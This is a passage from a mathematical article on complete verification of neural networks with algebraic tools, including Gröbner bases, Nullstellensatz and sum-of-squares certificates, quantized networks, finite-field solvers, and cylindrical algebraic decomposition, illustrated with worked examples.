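Inequalities on the inputs become equations too. For example, "at most one input is 1" means s = x₁ + x₂ is 0 or 1, so s² − s = 0. Expanding this and applying the field equations leaves 2x₁x₂ = 0, and the output must be 0. We can encode local robustness for a black-and-white image the same way. The number r of changed pixels is a sum with one term per pixel, where the term is xᵢ if the pixel was originally 0 and 1 − xᵢ if it was 1. Allowing at most k changes gives r(r − 1)…(r − k) = 0. We then eliminate every variable except the difference between two class scores and check the signs of the roots.

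### Why the test is complete

An ideal is radical if it contains a polynomial p whenever it contains some power of p. The earlier ideal with the constraint z₂ = 0 was not radical, since it contained (x₁ − x₂)² but not x₁ − x₂. With the field equations added, it contains both. Replacing each power of an input by the input itself gives

(x₁ − x₂)³ = x₁³ − 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² − x₂³ → x₁ − 3x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂ − x₂ = x₁ − x₂.

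The square is in the ideal, so the cube is too, and therefore so is x₁ − x₂.

To see why this always works, take for each input a the polynomial eₐ that is 1 at a and 0 at every other input. For the input (1, 0), it is x₁(1 − x₂). Using the field equations, we can rewrite any polynomial p in the input variables as the sum of p(a)eₐ over all inputs a. If a constraint f rules out the input a, then f(a) is not zero. The product f·eₐ reduces to f(a)eₐ, and dividing by the number f(a) shows that eₐ is in the ideal.

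If p is zero at every input that satisfies the constraints, then only ruled-out inputs contribute to its sum, so p is in the ideal. The ideal is therefore radical, and division proves every true equation. If no input satisfies the constraints, the same argument applies to p = 1, so the Nullstellensatz test finds a certificate exactly when there is no counterexample.

### Quantized networks

A quantized network stores its numbers in a few bits each, usually to save memory and energy. A binarized network uses a single bit, normally with the values −1 and 1, so the equation for an input is x² − 1 = 0. Every neuron in such networks has finitely many possible values, so the activation no longer has to be a polynomial. On k values, any function agrees with an interpolating polynomial of degree at most k − 1. For ReLU, this gives

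ReLU(t) = (t² + t)/2 on {−1, 0, 1}
ReLU(t) = (−t⁴ + 7t² + 6t)/12 on {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}.

The same method covers a binarized neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each input is −1 or 1. The sign equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

Interpolation can also represent rounding, which sometimes decides whether a property holds. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), whose output should be at least 2.7. In real arithmetic, the input (0.749, 0.498) gives 2.745. With six bits after the binary point, the output falls to about 2.69 and violates the property.

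The degree grows quickly with the number of levels. We can keep it low by giving each bit its own 0/1 variable, which requires more equations:

| Bits per number | Levels | Degree of the equation listing the levels | Degree of an interpolated activation | Equations if each bit is a variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | at most 1 | 1 quadratic, 1 linear |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at most 3 | 2 quadratic, 1 linear |
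| 4 | 16 | 16 | at most 15 | 4 quadratic, 1 linear |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | at most 255 | 8 quadratic, 1 linear |

The linear equation builds the number from its bits, for example t = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃. Bits also simplify ReLU. If the bit s is 1 exactly when t is negative, then ReLU(t) = (1 − s)t, which has degree 2 for any number of levels. But this encoding adds many weighted sums of bits to the system, and these are hard for Gröbner bases.

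### SAT and SMT solvers for the same networks

Most work on verifying these networks uses logic instead of algebra. A SAT solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a Boolean formula, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a SAT solver is enough when every component of the network is binary. Verifying partly binarized networks also requires arithmetic, and the paper's SMT tool handles both kinds of network.

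Sena and colleagues treated the network as software. They wrote the input set as an assumption and the property as an assertion, replaced activations with lookup tables, and used interval analysis to bound each variable before calling an SMT solver. In tests on 52 cases from image recognition and general machine learning, including the Iris dataset of flower measurements, they could verify networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour. A lookup table contains the same information as an interpolating polynomial, but its size grows only in proportion to the number of levels, and the solver doesn't have to multiply out high powers.

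Later work on binarized networks developed more specialised methods. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, verified networks for MNIST digits and aircraft collision avoidance, and suggested that faster verification might justify the trouble of training binarized networks. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) is closer to the algebraic approach. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) builds the network's constraints directly into a SAT solver and produces proofs that a separate program can check. Independent checking was one of the attractions of Nullstellensatz certificates, but for binarized networks it is no longer unique to the Gröbner basis approach.

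### Gröbner bases in finite-field solvers

Gröbner bases have an established role in SMT solvers for finite fields. The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. These solvers are mostly used for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

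Every element of this field satisfies xᵖ − x = 0, which is x² − x = 0 when p = 2. Adding this equation for each variable would make the Nullstellensatz test complete. But zero-knowledge proofs typically use primes of about 255 bits, so the equations would have degree around 2²⁵⁵, which is too high to be practical. Practical solvers leave them out and can therefore miss contradictions. For example, x² + 1 is never 0 modulo 3, yet 1 is not in the ideal it generates. The Gröbner-based solver in cvc5, a widely used SMT program, falls back on a search when this happens.

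Leaving out the high-degree equations doesn't remove every difficulty. Ozdemir, Pailoor and colleagues (2024), in *Split Gröbner Bases for Satisfiability Modulo Finite Fields*, consider a system that looks trivial:

xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = 0 for i from 1 to b
x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + … + 2ᵇ⁻¹x_b = 0
x_b·z = 1

When p is at least 2ᵇ, the sum can be 0 only if every bit is 0, which contradicts the last equation. But current algorithms take time exponential in b to compute the Gröbner basis. The weighted sum on its own is already a Gröbner basis, and so are the bit equations, so the difficulty comes from combining them. The earlier cvc5 solver could not prove that a number determines its 32 bits, even in a week.

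Ozdemir and colleagues therefore keep the weighted sums and the bit equations in two separate bases. The solver passes simple equations between the bases and uses a rule to add equations stating that equal numbers have equal bits. It settled 969 of 1,140 test problems within five minutes each, compared with 475 for the earlier solver, but still performed poorly on problems with division and remainders.

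The solver in *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (Isabel, Rodríguez-Carbonell and colleagues, 2026) goes further and computes a Gröbner basis only when methods that need less computation have failed. It solved 92.4% of 1,602 problems, against 83.4% for cvc5, and called its Gröbner module on only 2% of the unsatisfiable problems and 0.4% of the satisfiable ones. Most of the progress on these problems seems to come from avoiding Gröbner bases. However, *SMT Solving over Finite Field Arithmetic* (2023), which presents a competing method, credits Gröbner bases with an advantage on systems that have no solution, which are the systems that a true property produces.

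Nobody appears to have used these solvers to verify an input-output property of a neural network. The projects that Hader and Ozdemir (2024) list all concern code for zero-knowledge proofs. The closest case is zero-knowledge machine learning, where software compiles a trained network into constraints, which are equations over a finite field. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked which constraints follow from the others and can be removed. They compared their own approximate method with an exact check in cvc5 on five small networks, using integer arithmetic instead of cvc5's finite-field solver. Only the check on the smallest network, with 116 constraints, finished within the 24 hours, taking 11.4 hours.

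Ordinary quantized networks compute with fixed-width integers, where arithmetic is modulo a power of 2. These integers do not form a field, because even numbers have no inverse. *Equational Bit-Vector Solving via Strong Gröbner Bases* (2024) uses a variant of Gröbner bases designed for such arithmetic, which might suit these networks better.

### Does the basis just list every input?

With two inputs, we could have run the network four times. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 cases, which a computer can still check easily, but with 100 there are far too many. A Gröbner basis is useful only if computing it avoids listing every case, and the completeness argument above doesn't show that it does. That argument builds a certificate by ruling out the cases one at a time, which can require 2ⁿ terms for n inputs.

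Sometimes elimination cannot avoid listing a separate output for every input. If a network computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + …, each of the 2ⁿ binary inputs gives a different output, so the elimination polynomial has degree 2ⁿ. Networks whose trained weights have many digits will usually behave similarly, because two inputs rarely give exactly the same output. Checking only whether one bad output is possible avoids computing this polynomial, but even then a short proof may not exist.

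Researchers in proof complexity have shown this for several families of equations. They study polynomial calculus, which derives new polynomials from earlier ones, much as Buchberger's algorithm does, until it reaches 1. In *Graph Colouring is Hard for Algorithms Based on Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Gröbner Bases*, Lauria and Nordström (2023) study proofs that a graph cannot be coloured with k colours so that neighbours always differ. For some graphs, any such proof in 0/1 variables needs a degree proportional to the number of variables and exponentially many terms. This bound applies to every Gröbner-based algorithm that uses their encoding.

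The link between degree and size is a general theorem. As *Lower Bounds for CSP Hierarchies Through Ideal Reduction* (2025) states it, if the starting polynomials have degree at most D₀ and every proof needs degree at least D, then every proof has size at least

exp(Ω((D − D₀)²/n)),

where n is the number of variables and Ω hides a constant factor. If D is a fixed fraction of n and D₀ stays small, the exponent grows in proportion to n. Nor are the hard cases all specially constructed: *Graph Colouring Is Hard on Average for Polynomial Calculus and Nullstellensatz* (2025) shows that random ones can be hard too.

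These theorems are about graphs, but networks can encode equally hard problems. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) turns any Boolean formula into a binarized network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. The network has one input per variable and one neuron per clause. Deciding whether a binarized network can output 1 is therefore NP-complete, so no method can be fast on all such networks unless P = NP. This worst-case result doesn't tell us how hard trained networks are, and they may well be easier.

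A network's structure can keep the algebra small by limiting the number of possible outputs. A network that computes (x₁ + … + x₂₀)² has over a million possible inputs but only 21 possible outputs, so its elimination polynomial has degree 21. Coarse weights also limit the number of values a network can produce. If a neuron adds 20 inputs with whole-number weights between −8 and 7, the sum has at most 161 possible values.

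Some properties also have proofs of low degree. With 20 inputs, the field equations leave 1,048,576 monomials, but only 6,196 of them have degree 4 or less. A search restricted to that degree needs only linear algebra on those monomials. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) notes that, for any fixed degree limit, a version of the Gröbner basis algorithm runs in polynomial time and either finds a proof or shows that none exists within the limit. It adds that polynomial calculus was once a candidate to replace resolution, the logical rule behind most SAT solvers, but resolution has worked much better in practice.

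## A bound on the output over a continuous region

Most useful properties are inequalities over infinitely many inputs. One for the running example is that y ≤ 2 whenever x₁² + x₂² = 1. If it holds, the output can never be 3 on this circle, which the Gröbner basis computed earlier could not rule out. That basis contained the equation

x₂⁴ − x₂² + 9/16 = 0,

and the system had four complex solutions. To see whether any of them is real, write t for x₂². The equation becomes t² − t + 9/16 = 0, with discriminant 1 − 9/4 = −5/4, so t is not a real number. The square of a real x₂ would be real, so none of the four solutions is real and the output 3 is impossible.

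The same calculation works for any output c other than 0. The equation is then t² − t + c²/16 = 0, with discriminant 1 − c²/4, which is negative exactly when c is above 2 or below −2. The output 1 therefore occurs on the circle, but the output 3 does not. The Gröbner bases for these two outputs have the same leading terms, x₁ and x₂⁴, and differ only in their coefficients. Checking whether the basis contains the constant 1 cannot distinguish these cases, which is why Platzer, Quesel and Rümmer describe the Gröbner basis test as sound but incomplete for real arithmetic in *Real World Verification*.

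### Turning inequalities into equations

A counterexample to y ≤ 2 satisfies y > 2, and a Gröbner basis computation accepts only equations. Over the real numbers there is a standard translation. A number f is at least 0 exactly when f = s² for some real s, which we call a slack variable. It is strictly positive exactly when fz² = 1 for some real z. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, use the second device to rewrite x < y as (y − x)z² − 1 = 0. A counterexample to our bound is then a real solution of

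x₁² + x₂² − 1 = 0
(4x₁x₂ − 2)z² − 1 = 0.

This translation is exact over the real numbers, but it does not enforce the inequalities over the complex numbers. Every complex number is a square, so f = s² allows any value of f, and fz² = 1 requires only that f is not 0. The system above has complex solutions, for example the four points where y = 3, together with z = 1. Its ideal therefore does not contain 1, even though the bound is true.

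Platzer and colleagues point out that the translated test cannot even prove that a ≤ b and b ≤ c imply a ≤ c. The equations for a counterexample are

b − a = u², c − b = v², (a − c)w² = 1,

and they have the complex solution a = 1, b = c = 0, u = i, v = 0, w = 1.

### Certificates made of squares

The missing fact is that a sum of squares of real numbers is never negative. Take the system for the output 3 again, with f₁ = x₁² + x₂² − 1 and f₂ = 4x₁x₂ − 3. Then

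2f₁ − f₂ = 1 + 2(x₁ − x₂)².

At a real solution, the left side would be 0 and the right side would be at least 1, so there is no real solution. The argument does not apply to the complex solutions, because (x₁ − x₂)² equals −1/2 at each of them.

The real Nullstellensatz guarantees that such a proof always exists. It states that polynomials g₁, …, gₘ have no common real zero exactly when their ideal contains a polynomial of the form

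1 + s₁² + … + sₖ².

The corresponding condition in Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is that the ideal contains 1 itself, so the only difference is the added squares. If the given polynomials have rational coefficients, as ours do, the sᵢ can too.

The theorem also covers inequalities, once we have translated them. For the bound y ≤ 2, write g for the second equation's left side, (4x₁x₂ − 2)z² − 1. Then

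2z²f₁ − g = 1 + 2z²(x₁ − x₂)²,

which proves the bound. For the chain of inequalities a ≤ b ≤ c, the certificate is 1 + (uw)² + (vw)². Adding the first two equations gives c − a = u² + v², and multiplying by w² turns the third into −(u² + v²)w² = 1.

A direct version of the proof is easier to read:

2 − y = 2(x₁ − x₂)² − 2(x₁² + x₂² − 1).

On the circle the last term is 0, so 2 − y = 2(x₁ − x₂)² and y cannot exceed 2. The output equals 2 only at the two points of the circle where x₁ = x₂.

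### Searching for the squares

We found these squares by inspection. For larger systems, Platzer and colleagues combine Gröbner bases with semidefinite programming, a kind of numerical optimisation in which the unknown is a symmetric matrix Q. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is at least 0 for every real vector v. If p is a vector of monomials, then pᵀQp is a sum of squares, and every sum of squares of linear combinations of those monomials has this form.

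For the output 3, let the monomials be x₁ and x₂. A symmetric matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b gives the candidate

1 + ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂².

To test whether it is in the ideal, we compute its normal form. The Gröbner basis replaces x₁² by 1 − x₂² and x₁x₂ by 3/4, which leaves

(1 + a + 3b/2) + (c − a)x₂².

This is zero when c = a and b = −2(1 + a)/3. Ideal membership is now two linear equations in the matrix entries, as semidefinite programming requires. The matrix is positive semidefinite when a ≥ |b|, which simplifies to a ≥ 2. Choosing a = 2 gives the earlier certificate, 1 + 2(x₁ − x₂)². Choosing a = 3 gives another, 1 + 3x₁² − (16/3)x₁x₂ + 3x₂².

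The solver works in floating-point arithmetic, so its answer is only approximate. Platzer and colleagues round the matrix entries to nearby fractions, check exactly whether the result is a valid certificate, and increase the precision if it is not. This is easy when the matrix is well inside the permitted set, as it is at a = 3, but harder when the bound is tight. If y reaches 2 somewhere on the circle, every square in a certificate for y ≤ 2 must be 0 at that point, so the matrix is on the edge of the set and a small rounding error can push it out. It is therefore often easier to prove y ≤ 2.01 than y ≤ 2.

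The search also fails on a true property if the list of monomials is too short, so the procedure starts with low degrees and raises them. Platzer and colleagues prove that it eventually finds a certificate for every true property. If the property is false, no certificate exists and the search never stops. A complete verifier therefore has to look for counterexamples at the same time or use another method to decide when to stop.

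It is also not enough to look for squares that add up to the polynomial itself. Parrilo and Sturmfels, in *Minimizing Polynomial Functions*, give Motzkin's polynomial as an example:

m = x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂².

It is never below −1, but m plus a constant is not a sum of squares for any constant. Multiplying by a suitable positive polynomial solves the problem:

(x₁² + x₂²)²(m + 1) = x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² + 1)(x₁² + x₂² − 2)² + (x₁² − x₂²)².

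The right side expands into a sum of squares, so m + 1 cannot be negative. The multiplier raises the degree from 6 to 10, and in general we do not know in advance how large a multiplier we need.

### Regions described by inequalities

A box has inequalities of its own, and slack variables would add an unknown for each one. The Positivstellensatz handles them directly. Suppose a counterexample has to satisfy inequalities fᵢ ≥ 0, equations gⱼ = 0 and conditions hₖ ≠ 0. These have no common real solution exactly when there is an identity

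s + g + m² = 0

with three ingredients. The polynomial s is a sum of terms, each of which is a sum of squares times a product of some of the fᵢ. The polynomial g is in the ideal of the gⱼ, and m is a product of some of the hₖ. The empty product, 1, is allowed in both places. At a solution, s would be at least 0, g would be 0 and m² would be positive, so their sum could not be 0. That is the easy direction. Gilbert Stengle proved the other in 1974, that an identity exists whenever there is no solution.

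Take the claim that y ≤ 4 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. We can describe the square by 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂² ≥ 0, and then

4 − 4x₁x₂ = 2(1 − x₁²) + 2(1 − x₂²) + 2(x₁ − x₂)².

Every term on the right is at least 0 on the square, which proves the claim. To put this in the form of the theorem, we write the conditions for a counterexample as y − 4 ≥ 0 and y − 4 ≠ 0, then multiply the identity by y − 4. This gives −(y − 4)² on the left and s on the right, so s + (y − 4)² = 0.

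Products of linear constraints are sometimes enough. With the square described by −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,

4 − 4x₁x₂ = 2(1 − x₁)(1 + x₂) + 2(1 + x₁)(1 − x₂).

Handelman's theorem, which Parrilo and Sturmfels discuss, states that every polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded region with flat sides is a combination of such products with nonnegative coefficients. We can find the coefficients with linear programming alone. The theorem does not guarantee an identity for a tight bound, but sometimes one exists. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, y = 4x₁x₂ is 4 times the product of the left sides of the constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic could not prove this however finely we divided the square.

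For deeper networks, we can keep one equation per neuron and include them all in the search. This makes the matrix large, but each equation involves only neighbouring layers. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses this structure to replace the condition on one large matrix with conditions on several smaller ones, and reports experiments on ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks.

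### How large a certificate can be

A degree bound would tell us when to give up the search. Lombardi, Perrucci and Roy (2014), in *An elementary recursive bound for effective Positivstellensatz and Hilbert 17-th problem*, prove one that holds for every system, but it is a tower of five exponentials. For two variables and polynomials of degree 2, the bound is already larger than

2^(2^(2^65536)),

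while the certificate for our circle has degree 2. They also cite a lower bound. For every k ≥ 2 there is a system of k polynomials in k variables, with degree at most 2, for which every certificate has degree at least 2^(k−2). So some systems need exponentially high degree, and nobody knows how far above that the true worst case lies.

Better degree bounds are known for systems with finitely many solutions, such as the one for y = 3. *An Effective Positivstellensatz over the Rational Numbers for Finite Semialgebraic Sets* (Baldi, Krick and Mourrain, 2024) gives bounds for certificates with rational coefficients. When the equations form a suitable basis, these bounds grow linearly with the degree of the equations and with the regularity of the ideal, which is roughly the degree that calculations in the ideal must reach.

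For bounds on an output, the margin matters most. Let ε be the gap between the bound we want to prove and the true maximum. Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations*, determined how the required degree grows as ε shrinks. They found the results with extensive use of AI and checked them in the proof assistant Lean:

| Region | Degree that always suffices, up to a constant, and is sometimes needed |
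|---|---|
| Box | 1/ε^(1/4) |
| Any closed, bounded region, with products of constraints | log(1/ε)/ε^(1/2) |
| The same, without products, if the constraints imply a bound on the inputs algebraically | log²(1/ε)/ε^(1/2) |

The rate for a box also holds for balls, spheres and other regions whose constraints have independent gradients wherever they meet. On a box, a margin 10,000 times smaller raises the certificate's degree by a factor of about 10 in the worst case. In the least favourable regions the factor is about 100, ignoring the logarithms. Zhao and Gan (2026), in *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin*, obtain the last rate in the table with a constant that is the same for all polynomials of a given degree and size. They also show that one of the two logarithms disappears if the region has at most two inequality constraints. All these constants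 can depend heavily on the number of inputs, so the results describe how the degree grows as the margin shrinks on a fixed network, but not how it grows with the size of the network.

When the margin is zero, a certificate without products may not exist at all. A network with two layers of squaring units can compute

y = (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²),

which is at least 0 on the square. It is a product of constraints, so with products the proof is immediate. Without products there is no proof of y ≥ 0, and proving y ≥ −ε takes a degree proportional to 1/ε^(1/4). With products allowed, every true bound over a square has a certificate, including the tight ones. This is no longer true with three inputs. Motzkin's polynomial, written with a third variable so that every term has degree 6, is never negative but has no certificate on the cube even with products. The Positivstellensatz still applies to it,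 because that theorem also allows a multiplier on the polynomial itself.

### Finding the extremes instead

We can also decide a bound by computing the true maximum. On a smooth curve such as the circle, the output can be largest or smallest only at a critical point, where moving along the curve does not change it to first order. Lagrange's method expresses this by requiring the gradient of y to be a multiple λ of the gradient of x₁² + x₂² − 1:

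4x₂ = 2λx₁
4x₁ = 2λx₂
x₁² + x₂² = 1.

We add y = 4x₁x₂ and eliminate everything except y. Multiplying the first equation by x₁ and the second by x₂ and adding gives 8x₁x₂ = 2λ, so λ = y. Substituting each of the first two equations into the other gives (λ² − 4)x₁ = 0 and (λ² − 4)x₂ = 0. The inputs cannot both be 0 on the circle, so

y² − 4 = 0.

The maximum output is therefore 2 and the minimum is −2, which proves y ≤ 2. Because the circle is connected, every output between −2 and 2 also occurs.

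In larger problems, the number of complex critical points determines how much computation is needed. Parrilo and Sturmfels note that a polynomial of degree 2d in n unrestricted variables typically has (2d − 1)ⁿ of them. For degree 4 and 15 variables this is about 14 million, while the matrix in the corresponding sum-of-squares search has only 136 rows. In their 2001 experiments on random polynomials, this search gave the exact minimum every time. However, they chose polynomials dominated by the terms xᵢ^(2d), and trained networks need not have this form.

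A real critical value can come from a non-real critical point, so we have to check that the critical point itself is real before reading off the extreme values. For example, suppose a network with one input computes y = (x² + 1)². Its critical points satisfy 4x(x² + 1) = 0, so they are 0, i and −i, and elimination gives y(y − 1) = 0. Both roots are real, but y = 0 occurs only at i and −i, so the true minimum is 1. Parrilo and Sturmfels state that the minimum is the smallest real value found at any complex critical point. That value is 0 here, so their statement is too strong.

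### Counting real solutions

Two nineteenth-century methods count the real solutions exactly, using only rational arithmetic. Approximate solutions are not enough to determine which solutions are real, because rounding can turn a very small imaginary part into 0, or 0 into a very small imaginary part.

Sturm's method works on a polynomial in one variable. Start with p₀ = p and its derivative p₁, then repeatedly divide each polynomial by the next and take minus the remainder. Write down the signs of all the polynomials at the left end of an interval and count how often the sign changes along the list. Do the same at the right end. The first count minus the second is the number of different real roots between the two ends, provided neither end is a root. For p = x₂⁴ − x₂² + 9/16, the list is

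p₀ = x₂⁴ − x₂² + 9/16
p₁ = 4x₂³ − 2x₂
p₂ = x₂²/2 − 9/16
p₃ = −(5/2)x₂
p₄ = 9/16.

We count all the real roots using the signs for very large negative and very large positive x₂. The table compares the outputs 3 and 1.

| Output | Signs at the far left | Changes | Signs at the far right | Changes | Real roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | + − + + + | 2 | + + + − + | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | + − + − + | 4 | + + + + + | 0 | 4 |

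The basis gives x₁ as a polynomial in x₂ with real coefficients, so each real root for x₂ gives exactly one real solution of the system. The count for x₂ is therefore also the count for the whole system. Not every Gröbner basis has this form.

Hermite's method does not need it. Suppose the system has finitely many complex solutions, and list the monomials that no leading term of the Gröbner basis divides. Here they are 1, x₂, x₂² and x₂³. For each pair of monomials, multiply them and add up the values of the product at all the solutions, counted with multiplicity. We can compute these sums from normal forms without knowing the solutions. For the output 3 they are:

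| | 1 | x₂ | x₂² | x₂³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1/4 |
| **x₂²** | 2 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| **x₂³** | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −11/8 |

This symmetric matrix has two positive and two negative eigenvalues. The number of nonzero eigenvalues, 4, is the number of distinct complex solutions. The number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones, 0, is the number of distinct real solutions. For the output 1, all four eigenvalues are positive and all four solutions are real. Exact elimination on the matrix gives the signs of the eigenvalues without computing the eigenvalues themselves.

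For any combination q of the monomials, the matrix gives the sum of q² over all the solutions. A real solution contributes the square of a real number, which adds one positive direction. Two conjugate solutions contribute (u + iv)² + (u − iv)² = 2u² − 2v², which adds one positive and one negative direction. These cancel in the count, leaving only the real solutions.

The same method can check whether a bound holds at the critical points. If we multiply every product by a polynomial h before adding, the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones becomes the number of real solutions with h > 0 minus the number with h < 0. To test the claim that y ≤ 1.9 on the circle, we take h = y − 1.9. All four critical points are real, h is nonzero at each, and the difference is 0, so h must be positive at two of them and the claim is false. The critical points have irrational coordinates,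 but the nearby input (3/5, 4/5) is a rational counterexample with output 1.92.

### Boxes

The maximum over a box can lie in the interior, where all the partial derivatives are 0, or on the boundary. On an edge, only the derivative along the edge has to be 0, and at a corner none of them do. On each face, every input is fixed at its lower limit, fixed at its upper limit or free to vary between them, so a box with n inputs has 3ⁿ faces, counting the interior as one. A square has nine (the interior, four edges and four corners), and a box with 20 inputs has about 3.5 billion.

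For the running example on the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the only critical point in the interior is (0, 0), where the output is 0. The edge x₁ = 1 has no critical points because y = 4x₂ has slope 4 along it, and the other three edges have none for similar reasons. The output at each corner is either 4 or −4, so the maximum over the square is 4.

We can avoid treating the faces one at a time. For every input, either xᵢ is 1 or −1, or the derivative of y with respect to xᵢ is 0. One equation per input expresses this:

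(1 − xᵢ²) · ∂y/∂xᵢ = 0.

For the running example, the equations after dividing by 4 are (1 − x₁²)x₂ = 0 and (1 − x₂²)x₁ = 0. Their solutions are the origin and the four corners, and elimination gives y³ − 16y = 0, whose roots are −4, 0 and 4. In general, some real solutions lie outside the box, and Hermite's method with a suitable h excludes them from the count.

Even when written as one system, the problem can still take a lot of computation to solve. If the output has degree D, the n equations have degree up to D + 1 and together have up to (D + 1)ⁿ complex solutions. For the earlier network with ten inputs and degree 32, that limit is 33¹⁰, or about 1.5 quadrillion.

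### When critical points need more care

Some networks have infinitely many critical points. For example, the critical points of y = (x₁ + x₂)² form the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The output still takes only finitely many values at its critical points, because it is constant on each connected piece of the critical set. In this example, elimination gives y = 0. We must still find out which values belong to real points. Parrilo and Sturmfels mention perturbing the polynomial. Adding δx₁² for a small positive δ leaves the origin as the only critical point and changes the output by at most δ on the square. An exact method keeps δ as a symbol through the calculation and lets it go to 0 at the end.

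The region must also be closed and bounded. Suppose the inputs can be any real numbers and

y = x₁² + (x₁x₂ − 1)².

The only critical point is (0, 0), where y = 1. The output can be lower than this, as the input (0.5, 2) gives y = 0.25. Along the inputs (1/k, k), the output is 1/k², which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so y has no minimum. A verifier that used the value at the critical point as a lower bound would be unsound, which is worse than being incomplete.

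A poor description of the region can cause the same kind of error. If we write the circle as (x₁² + x₂² − 1)² = 0, the gradient of the left side is 0 everywhere on the circle. Lagrange's equations then require both inputs to be 0, but that point is not on the circle, so the method finds no extremes. A sound program has to include the points where the gradients of the constraints are linearly dependent.

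### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in the 1970s, covers all these cases. It divides the input space into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the problem changes sign within a cell. Testing one point per cell then decides any combination of equations and inequalities, with no restriction on the region.

The method removes one variable at a time. For the circle and the output 3, the polynomials are x₁² + x₂² − 1 and 4x₁x₂ − 3. We first find the values of x₂ at which the picture above x₂ can change. The circle begins and ends at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1. The curve 4x₁x₂ = 3 goes off to infinity at x₂ = 0. The two curves could cross only where 16x₂⁴ − 16x₂² + 9 = 0, which has no real roots. The values −1, 0 and 1 divide the x₂ line into three points and four intervals, and we test one value in each:

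| Test values of x₂ | Points of the circle | Outputs there |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | none | none |
| −1 and 1 | x₁ = 0 | 0 |
| −1/2 and 1/2 | x₁ = ±0.866 | ±1.732 |
| 0 | x₁ = ±1 | 0 |

At every test point, y − 3 is negative. Its sign cannot change between the dividing values, so y is below 3 on the whole circle. A point with y ≥ 3 would have been a counterexample.

*SMT for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic* (Kremer, 2020) describes CAD as complete but doubly exponential in complexity, and Gröbner bases as a standard tool of limited applicability in this setting. Lombardi and colleagues point out that critical-point methods can decide in singly exponential time whether a real solution exists, because they eliminate all the variables in one step. Modern SMT solvers reduce the work by computing cells only where needed. As Wang (2024) explains in *clauseSMT*, such a solver tries a value for one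 variable and, if that fails, uses CAD to exclude the whole surrounding cell.

Gröbner bases can help before the decomposition starts. Elimination had already produced the polynomial 16x₂⁴ − 16x₂² + 9, up to the factor of 16, as the last element of the basis for y = 3. The basis also gives x₁ in terms of x₂, so each root determines x₁ without further search. For a network, the most useful step is to substitute away the hidden units, because the number of variables is the main reason CAD is slow. As before, this raises the degree, and in some cases a Gröbner basis is so much larger than the original system that it slows the decomposition down.

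### Which combinations are complete

Complete verification takes two steps when the network has rational weights and the property is described by polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. The first step computes a Gröbner basis of the translated counterexample system. If the basis contains 1, the property is true. Otherwise the property may be true or false, so this step alone is sound but not complete, and a second step must look for real solutions. Root counting is enough when there are finitely many complex solutions, and CAD works in every case.

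Platzer and colleagues compared these methods on 97 problems from the verification of physical control systems, textbook algorithms and geometry. Gröbner bases alone did poorly on many of them. The two fastest programs, in Mathematica and Redlog, used CAD and related methods. Combining Gröbner bases with sums of squares was competitive with a standard form of CAD, and clearly better than a search based on the Positivstellensatz in the same software. The combination also solved a different set of problems from a more refined Positivstellensatz program, and together they solved 84 of the 97. The CAD programs return an answer without a simple proof, so users have to trust a long, intricate calculation, whereas anyone can check a sum of squares by multiplying it out.

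## The distance from an input to a classifier's decision boundary

A bound on an output covers a region chosen in advance. For robustness, it is often more useful to know how far an input can move before its classification changes. In *Algebraic Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, a revised version of the paper cited earlier, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) compute this distance for polynomial networks. They also count the candidates for the nearest point on the decision boundary, which gives a measure of difficulty that depends on the network and not on the software.

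### Robustness as a distance

A classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Polynomial scores change continuously as the input moves, so another class's score must equal the predicted class's score before it can exceed it. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where the two highest scores are equal. If the nearest such input is at distance r from a given input, the prediction stays the same for all inputs closer than r.

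In the running example, the boundary is the two coordinate axes, and the input (3, 1) is at distance 1 from it. Any radius below 1, such as 0.9, is therefore safe, and any radius above 1, such as 1.1, is not.

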